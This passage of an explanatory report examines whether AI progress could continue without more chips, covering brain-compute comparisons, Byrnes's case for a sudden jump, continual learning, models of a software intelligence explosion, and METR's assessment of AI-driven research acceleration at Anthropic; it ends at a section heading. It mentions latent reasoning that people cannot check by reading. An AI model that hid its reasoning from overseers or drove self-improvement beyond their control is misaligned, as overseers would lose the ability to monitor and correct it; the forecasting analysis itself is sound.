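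Carlsmith thinks 10^15 floating-point operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Physics sets a rough upper limit, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain's 20 watts could power only about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second.

Thirty years last about a billion seconds, which gives these totals:

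| Computing rate (FLOP a second) | Total over thirty years | Compared with the Grok 4 run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | 50,000 times less |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | 500 times less |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | 5 times less |
| 10^21 | 10^30 FLOP | 2,000 times more |

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, a single H100 roughly matches it, and a thousand of them could do thirty years' worth of its computing, about 10^24 FLOP, in under two weeks. GPT-3 used about a third of that total in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 5x a year since then. Training runs passed 10^24 FLOP years ago without producing a model that could do everything an adult can. Unless the brain's true figure is near the bottom of the table, the brain achieves more with each operation than those models did.

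The gap in text is larger. Suppose a person hears and reads 30,000 words a day, equal to about three hours of steady talk. Over thirty years, that comes to about 330 million words, or roughly 440 million tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many.

The brain also uses little energy. At 20 watts, it uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would use around 100 million kilowatt-hours on H100s, not counting cooling. That is nearly 20,000 times as much as the brain. But a developer can train a model once and then copy it, while every child has to learn from scratch. If the model is copied 20,000 times, the training energy per copy is about what one person's brain uses in thirty years.

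### Where the comparison is weak

Carlsmith's figures are for a computing rate that would probably be enough with the right software, though that software may be very hard to create. Other methods could need less computing. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treats the brain's computing as an upper bound and adjusts Carlsmith's estimate downwards. But Carlsmith stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts interviewed may have leaned towards low figures. A machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

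A newborn's brain does not start as a blank network either, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. A thirty-year total leaves out that search. But the human genome limits how much evolution could pass on. It holds about 750 megabytes, a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters take up at 4 bits each, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is far too little to store an encyclopedia but plenty for an excellent learning method. The method is therefore probably compact, though it may still be hard to find.

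A word count also leaves out most of what a person learns from. If each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, it delivers some 6 × 10^15 bits in thirty years of waking life, several times as many as 45 trillion tokens contain. Much of this is repetitive, and people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so vision can't be the whole explanation. People also choose what to look at and test their guesses by acting.

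Finally, language models learn much more than any person knows, including dozens of languages and the details of thousands of specialities. A model with one adult's knowledge might need much less text. This narrows the gap by an unknown amount, though it doesn't explain why people can often learn a new skill from a few examples.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. Humans used this same brain design to invent farming, science and computers, none of which had helped their ancestors survive on the African savannah. An AI built on the same principles could learn robotics or industrial design as a person does, without a separate engineering project for each.

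On this view, language models depend on imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but not far past it. Children can do more than imitate. In Nicaragua, children who had not been exposed to a grammatical sign language created one. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to resemble AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it well beyond that level took very little more.

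Byrnes guesses that human-level AI of this kind could run on one gaming graphics card and train from scratch on something similar, with a thousandth of the compute that language models took in 2022. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. A full training run might take a couple of weeks. If the system needed thirty years of experience, it would have to learn about 800 times faster than a person to finish in that time, which might require hundreds of cards. That is still very few by industry standards, so a freeze on new chips would hardly delay such a system.

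The argument that a compact learning method exists is fairly strong, because brains contain one, but the claim that development would be so quick is much weaker. Developers might make up for the faults of a new design's weak versions with more speed, size or copies. Those versions could then be useful long before they reached human level, and progress would look gradual. Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck were slow to remove, and he sees none. But people are born with many drives and reflexes that steer what they learn, and researchers might have to work out artificial versions one at a time. Byrnes expects the vast literature on the brain to make these details easy to fill in. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* found this part of the case unconvincing and thought that many earlier arguments for gradual progress applied to any design.

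The main premise of Byrnes's essay is that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he does not argue for it there. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

### The bitter lesson and the record of gradual gains

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that as computing power grows, general methods such as search and learning keep beating attempts to build human knowledge into AI. If this pattern continues, a brain-like design that worked on one gaming card would soon work much better on 100,000 data-centre chips, and the companies with the most chips would keep their advantage. This weakens the idea that hardware would stop mattering, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump in AI ability.

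In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital interview with Sutton and Khurram Javed, Sutton says AI needs sophisticated algorithms that scale with computation. He considers language models both a good and a bad example of the bitter lesson, because they made excellent use of computing at first but depend on a finite supply of human text. Javed adds that synthetic data doesn't remove this dependence as long as human experts decide which data to make.

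The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning from its own experience and runs on 20 watts. One H100 uses 35 times as much power, so meeting the target would almost certainly require new hardware.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes treats the history of language models as weak evidence either way about how quickly a brain-like design would improve. Byrnes takes the small gains in core learning algorithms since 2018 as a sign that researchers soon get close to the best a design can do with the available data and hardware. If so, they might get there just as quickly with a brain-like design. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of training runs, so much of its benefit arrived over several years.

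Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), expects a new design to continue the existing trend. In the past, new designs let developers keep getting better results from scale after an older design stopped delivering them efficiently. While language models still improve with scale, the leading companies have little reason to pursue other designs. If the models stopped improving, he predicts a few months of confusion before progress resumed at the old rate. With a fixed stock of chips, companies would have a stronger reason to look for alternatives, and could test them at the scale they had already reached. But progress could not resume at the old rate if that rate depended on buying more chips.

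### Learning after release

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack this ability because their parameters stay fixed after release. A model can use what it learns in a conversation only while the text remains in its input or in stored notes. Simply continuing to train the model often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages older skills.

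Continual learning could save both training and test-time compute. Training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as reading it, so one training pass over a company's documents takes about as much compute as reading them in three sessions. A model that remembered the documents could save much more compute than the training used over thousands of sessions. In practice, one pass rarely teaches a model enough, and stored caches already avoid much of the rereading. If every customer had different weights, the chips could also no longer read one shared copy of the weights to serve everyone.

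Researchers disagree about whether notes could be enough for a model with fixed weights to learn a new subject. In a discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines a model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model has only a limited number of layers in which to build up these ideas each time it produces a token. Byrnes predicts that it would fail however many notes it wrote, because it would have to build up the ideas from the notes again on every pass. A critic replied that a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers could absorb at once. The critic also doubted that automating AI research requires learning so many new concepts.

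Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment that tested this. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents achieved a lot by exchanging messages, but their training data covered that field well.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) turned existing benchmarks into sequences in which subjects and facts changed over time. Methods that only rewrote the model's instructions adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later stages. Reinforcement learning during use was best at learning updated facts, although unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. The results suggest that better instructions are enough for some changes but others require updating the model's weights, though these sequences are much simpler than months of work in a job.

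A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed to a shortcut, Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA, which trains a second network to turn a document directly into a small set of extra weights. Byrnes doubts that this is real continual learning, because it may not let a model keep building new concepts on earlier ones.

Customers and regulators rely on safety reviews and tests of one particular set of weights, so even a method that works perfectly would make those results out of date whenever it changed the weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this as a bigger drawback than chip time and proposes a way for a model to update its weights without changing the released file.

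### Recurrent designs, internal reasoning and world models

Like the LSTM, newer recurrent and state-space models carry forward a summary of fixed size. In a simple version,

h(t) = A × h(t−1) + B × x(t)

where x(t) is the new token, h(t) is the updated summary, and A and B determine what the model keeps and adds. The work per token stays the same however long the text is. Genewein and colleagues mention two such designs, Mamba and S4, as a possible way to process texts of any length.

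A summary of fixed size cannot hold every detail of an ever longer text, so some developers combine such summaries with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from 2025, uses ordinary attention in only a quarter of its layers. The remaining savings may be modest, because compressed attention like DeepSeek's already greatly reduces the computing needed for long texts.

Another idea is to let a model reason in its internal states instead of in words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 passes on at most 17 bits to the next step, while the internal state behind that choice contains thousands of numbers. In Coconut, a 2024 experiment by Meta researchers, a small model fed its last internal state back in as the next input. This worked better than written reasoning on a logic puzzle that required planning, and took fewer steps, but it did worse on school mathematics. Training is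 also slower, because a chip can process all the tokens of a written solution in parallel but has to compute internal steps one after another. People can't check such reasoning by reading it.

A learned world model predicts what will happen after each possible action, so an AI system can practise or plan in its own simulation. This mainly reduces the amount of real experience the system needs. EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learns a model of each video game it plays, nearly matched an earlier program's scores after 500 times less play, partly by using more computing on each move. However, small errors add up over long predictions, as they do in long reasoning, and games are much easier to predict than an office or a street. Javed therefore wants agents to keep correcting their simulators from real experience.

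### Why this route is so hard to forecast

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current approach from paradigm shifts. They class continual learning and much longer memory as evolutions, because large research communities already work on them with frontier models, and they expect AI to need some of these to reach human level. A paradigm shift would be a bigger change, such as a completely new architecture or way of training. They consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict, partly because researchers will probably find them only after the current approach reaches its limits. Some of their examples of paradigm shifts, such as brain-like chips and analog computing, would need new hardware.

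With no scaling curve to extend for an undiscovered design, Alexander offers a rule of thumb based on how long ago the last breakthrough came. If T years have passed, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

T / (T + t)

One crude rule estimates the wait for the next breakthrough from the time since the last one. The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important design within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a change as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. More researchers, and eventually AI researchers, could shorten the wait. These estimates depend on which past discoveries count as breakthroughs, and they don't indicate how much compute the next one would save.

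Suppose there is a 25% chance that a design needing a thousandth of the compute appears within three years, and otherwise no new design appears. The average gain is about 250x, but averaging on a logarithmic scale gives 5.6x, and the most likely outcome is no gain. Ordinary efficiency progress of 3x a year would give a 27x gain over the same three years.

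## Could AI that does AI research sustain progress on fixed hardware?

More researchers could find efficient algorithms or an entirely new design sooner, and AI systems could serve as those researchers. Cunningham and colleagues quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

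If AI systems that do AI research discovered a method that halved the compute each of them needs, the same chips could run twice as many of them, and this larger workforce would look for the next improvement. If the feedback were strong enough, AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's conclusion does not follow from his premise. Even if AI did all AI research, each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that the larger workforce could not keep up.

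### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Economists usually describe the discovery of ideas with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology (in this case, algorithmic efficiency), dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

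g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

With a constant number of researchers, growth slows down as A rises. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort is proportional to efficiency, so we can replace R with a multiple of A:

g = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to software research, or r. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles per doubling of cumulative research effort.

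A worked example shows why 1 is the threshold. Suppose that no work is duplicated, and that each round doubles all the research done so far. The second round then needs twice as much research as the first. With r = 0.7, the first round makes AI researchers 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as efficient, so the chips can run 1.62 times as many. Twice the work with 1.62 times the workforce takes 1.23 times as long. With r = 1.3, the workforce grows 2.46-fold and the second round takes only 0.81 times as long. If the first round takes a year, this gives:

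| Round | Length, r = 0.7 | Efficiency afterwards | Length, r = 1.3 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 1.6x | 12.0 months | 2.5x |
| 2 | 14.8 months | 2.6x | 9.7 months | 6.1x |
| 3 | 18.2 months | 4.3x | 7.9 months | 14.9x |

Even when r is 0.7, efficiency would rise about 16-fold in ten years with the feedback, compared with 4.5-fold if the number of AI researchers never grew. With r = 1.3, each round would be so much shorter than the last that infinitely many would fit into a little over five years. No real technology improves infinitely, so r would have to fall at some point, for instance as algorithms approached the best possible.

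The equation may also fail because economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. A software intelligence explosion would multiply research effort many times within a few years, far outside the range of the data.

### Eth and Davidson's case and the estimates of r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that better software alone could sustain progress. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, and ask whether diminishing returns would stop the feedback. They compare how quickly efficiency has doubled in several fields of software with how quickly research inputs have grown. This gives r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time research inputs double, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. If efficiency triples each year while research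 effort doubles, for example, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. Their estimates run from 1 to 4, so ideas do get harder to find, but apparently not fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Others have estimated r in single fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it for computer vision in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers vision and language models. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI collects these figures and adds a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

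| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several fields of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

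Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The figure for language models is the highest and the most relevant, though it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4x a year. If efficiency improves 3x a year, r is about 1.3, and if it improves 10x a year, r is 2.7. With Byrnes's figure of 30% a year for core learning algorithms, r would be only 0.3.

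All these estimates cover years when developers were also buying more chips. If some of the progress came from having more chips for experiments, dividing total progress by staff growth alone overestimates r.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

In the simple model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, to show why this is a problem. The simple model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

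Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of work on one holds back the research as a whole.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans become the bottleneck. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let σ describe how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research cannot exceed what the human staff would produce alone by more than a factor of

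1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, this limit is about 6x when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370x when it can do 90%. If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it more efficient would therefore soon stop speeding up research further.

If AI becomes more capable but not more efficient, progress is limited by the number of AI researchers the chips can run. As these researchers learn new tasks, the same number of them must cover more kinds of work. Their total effort stays constant while ideas get harder to find, so progress slows. Only efficiency gains make it possible to run more AI researchers on the same chips, so these gains take the place of population growth.

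An explosion requires efficiency returns and capability returns to both exceed 1, so the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. Efficiency returns are the r of the simple model, applied to the compute needed to run AI. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by tasks only humans can do doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

### Tadepalli's measurements

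Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth with a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the hardware-adjusted price of answering graduate-level science questions, about 3.2x a year. The rest is split equally among the 2024 baseline for pretraining, an older estimate for image recognition, and the part of past algorithmic progress that did not depend on scale, which was only about 1.1x a year. The average is 2.5x a year. Dividing the logarithm of that figure (0.92) by the logarithm of staff growth (0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

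Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023 on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 46% of this growth came from better software and the rest from more training compute, according to a calculation based on work by Whitfill and colleagues. Tadepalli counts only the software part because only that part could drive an explosion on fixed chips.

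The next step is to estimate how much more research AI could do as its time horizon grows. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, its share of the work depends on how much working time people spend on tasks of each length. Tadepalli estimates this from the time that skilled people took on METR's test tasks. In the fitted distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. An AI that could do half the work would be able to do 80% after one doubling and 92% after two.

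The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At the central estimate, doubling cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold, more than the twofold increase needed.

This is the more speculative of the two estimates. Only 96 tasks had measured human times, and 15 of those took longer than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours, while much important research takes months. When Tadepalli fits the distribution to tasks longer than one hour, instead of four, the same calculation gives capability returns of about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which many research problems lack.

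Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the six inputs.

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both capability and efficiency | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. At the central estimate, reducing efficiency returns by 6% would prevent an explosion, so small errors in the data can reverse the answer.

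### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

Tadepalli says that the share of simulations is not a probability. It depends on the input ranges, which Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. For example, every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 is equally likely in the simulations, although nobody has measured σ for AI research. Another economist could reasonably choose a different range or weight the four estimates of efficiency differently.

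These choices have large effects. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The probability a reader takes from the model should therefore depend heavily on which estimates of algorithmic progress they trust.

The simulations also vary only the model's inputs, not its equations, so they don't account for the possibility that the equations are wrong or leave out something important. One large omission is the compute needed to train better models and run experiments. The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. If Tadepalli had included compute for training and experiments, a shortage of either could have stopped the acceleration in simulations that count as explosions.

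Other omissions could make an explosion more likely. The model never reaches full automation, though some forecasters expect it within a few years. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only more efficient at that task. If excellent judgement led to approaches that no amount of ordinary research would find, the model would underestimate the value of that judgement.

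### Experiments need chips too

AI companies use most of their research compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the stock of chips stayed the same, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this would slow them down depends on whether labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and research effort cannot grow past some limit without more compute. Progress slows once effort reaches that limit, because ideas keep getting harder to find.

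An essay from Forethought, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a case with an elasticity slightly below 1. A standard formula for research effort is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour and K is compute, both set to 1 today. If ρ is −0.2, the elasticity is about 0.83. As L grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and R approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. Unlimited superintelligent labour would thus speed up AI research only about 30-fold. That would still be an enormous change, but it would be temporary, because diminishing returns would then gradually slow progress.

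The essay quotes Epoch AI, which argued that labour and capital are often complements in other industries, and that without a good direct estimate, this should count as evidence about AI research. Critics reply that the limit depends on the year to which the formula is applied. For 2012, the formula implies that unlimited chips could have sped up researchers only 32-fold, which is hard to believe given how much AI research has gained from larger computers since then.

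Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is near zero, a shortage of compute would stop the acceleration, however many AI researchers there were.

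The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how large an experiment has to be. A fixed stock of chips allows many experiments if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but few if they must test each idea near the scale of the largest models. Small experiments reveal less about methods that work best in large runs, so this objection partly overlaps with the scale dependence of past gains.

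A hardware freeze would help in one way, by stopping the growth in compute needed for a full-scale experiment. During the years Whitfill and Wu studied, that requirement rose because the largest training runs kept growing. If the largest runs stopped growing, a company could keep running the same number of full-scale experiments each year, but it would have to divide them among a rapidly growing number of automated researchers.

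Counting experiments as a research input can also lower the estimate of r. In one calculation that Tadepalli reports, compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7x a year. Total research inputs therefore grow faster than staff, and estimated efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

The threshold for acceleration may also rise. Suppose research effort is proportional to labour to the power of one-third multiplied by experimental compute to the power of two-thirds, in line with their shares of spending. On fixed chips, ten times as much AI labour would then increase research effort only 2.2-fold, and progress would accelerate only if r exceeded 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

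However, better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a test model, researchers can run twice as many tests. If algorithms improved as much for experiments as for running AI researchers, the threshold would return to 1. AI researchers with good judgement could also choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. The objection is therefore strongest for ideas that researchers can test only in very large runs.

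This suggests that AI would speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as code that makes a model run faster, and smaller ones for new model designs. This uneven progress could produce a growth spurt that soon ends. If two processes each use half of a model's compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency improves only 1.8-fold. Even if that process came to use no compute at all, total efficiency would only double.

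### Dividing research among a million AI researchers

Even if a company could run enough experiments, it might not be able to use all its AI researchers at once. The standard equation accounts for duplicated work, but under it each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, without limit. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make progress a thousand times as fast.

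Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up, coordinating and combining their work. One example is the software that lets a team of AI agents work on a single project.

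What happens after AI automates research then depends on how quickly this technology improves:

| Improvement in the ability to work in parallel | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | The standard model holds, with an explosion if r is above 1 |
| Slower than research effort but faster than technology as a whole | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

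We cannot tell from past values of r which of these cases applies. Trammell thinks companies have usually had too few researchers, rather than too little ability to coordinate them, so historical data contain little information about the limit. In this model, an r below 1 would still rule out an explosion, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

Progress is limited partly by how long experiments take. A company with many chips can run many experiments at once, but each step in a training run depends on earlier ones. If a new method requires ten experiments in a row and each takes two weeks, developing it takes 20 weeks no matter how many AI researchers are available. Faster chips would shorten the sequence, but a company with fixed hardware has to rely on better software or smaller experiments.

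Coordination is the other limit. At the speeds given earlier for a trillion-parameter model, one rack of 72 chips could run about 10,000 agents that write as quickly as OpenAI's did in the Navier–Stokes project. A million agents would need about 100 racks, or perhaps 4,000 if they all worked with very long texts. The largest companies could run a million agents today if they had a suitable model, but they would have to find a million useful tasks that don't overlap.

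Trammell offers several replies to this argument. Copies of an AI model can share code and experimental records without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. AI systems will presumably not leave to found competing companies. Individual AI researchers can also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without making the team larger.

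Shared blind spots are currently a disadvantage for AI teams. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But developers can change a neural network much more freely than anyone can change a brain, so they may eventually be able to build AI teams more varied than any group of humans.

There is little evidence on where the limit lies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an AI agent worked on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests steep diminishing returns for an agent working alone, though a team might do better.

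Trammell proposes giving the same kind of problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period. This would show at what size extra agents start to duplicate work or spend too much effort on coordination. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that limit rises. The fixed period matters because in a longer test the agents would also slow down as the remaining improvements became harder to find.

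### Which measurements are missing

Cunningham and colleagues, in work published in September 2026, express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three quantities:

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

They put the first at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index and estimate the third at about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since early 2025, based on a survey that probably overstates the benefit. They think the effect is growing.

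Better data could change each of the three. For the first, outsiders know little about how much compute developers have used to train models since 2024, so they cannot reliably tell how much efficiency has improved. They also lack a breakdown of research budgets into staff, experiments and the inference compute that AI researchers use. Almost no public data exist on this inference compute, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than staff numbers, estimates of r based on staff may be higher than its current value.

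The second quantity is the hardest to measure. Surveys ask researchers how much AI helps them, but the condition depends on how much more a slightly better model would help. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials in which some researchers get a more capable model than others. For the third quantity, they want estimates of efficiency at several training scales, which would show how much of the gain remains when training runs stop growing.

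A company could test whether labour can replace experiments by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would help very little, compute is probably the bottleneck.

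Ho and Whitfill also call for experiments to settle the debate. A commenter on their article doubted that new experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research. The commenter would rather study the research tasks that AI would have to take over, and whether limited data, poor generalization or the inability to keep learning prevents it from doing them.

Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether Tadepalli's model predicts an explosion, while learning all five of the model's other inputs would remove 24%. AI companies already have much of the information needed to estimate this rate, since they know how much compute they used to train and run each of their models.

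## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic let staff from METR, an outside organization, spend eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026 examining some of its internal data. The METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

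### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

The public evidence is mostly a capability index, Anthropic's version of the one Epoch AI publishes. METR compared how quickly scores on it rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including recent unreleased models, which outsiders can't see, raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

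The interval understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

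METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably helped in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI help alone would have produced a speed-up of about 1.7x. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

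Readers cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be the most useful evidence on what AI could do without more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but the public cannot check that finding either.

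Even so, the assessment is much better evidence than Anthropic's earlier staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of those surveys, which Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automation rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

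Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the twofold threshold.

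On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm that AI has already doubled the pace. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the published evidence shows that Anthropic had already met the threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish a speed-up slightly below two from one slightly above it.

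### Why Google DeepMind saw no acceleration

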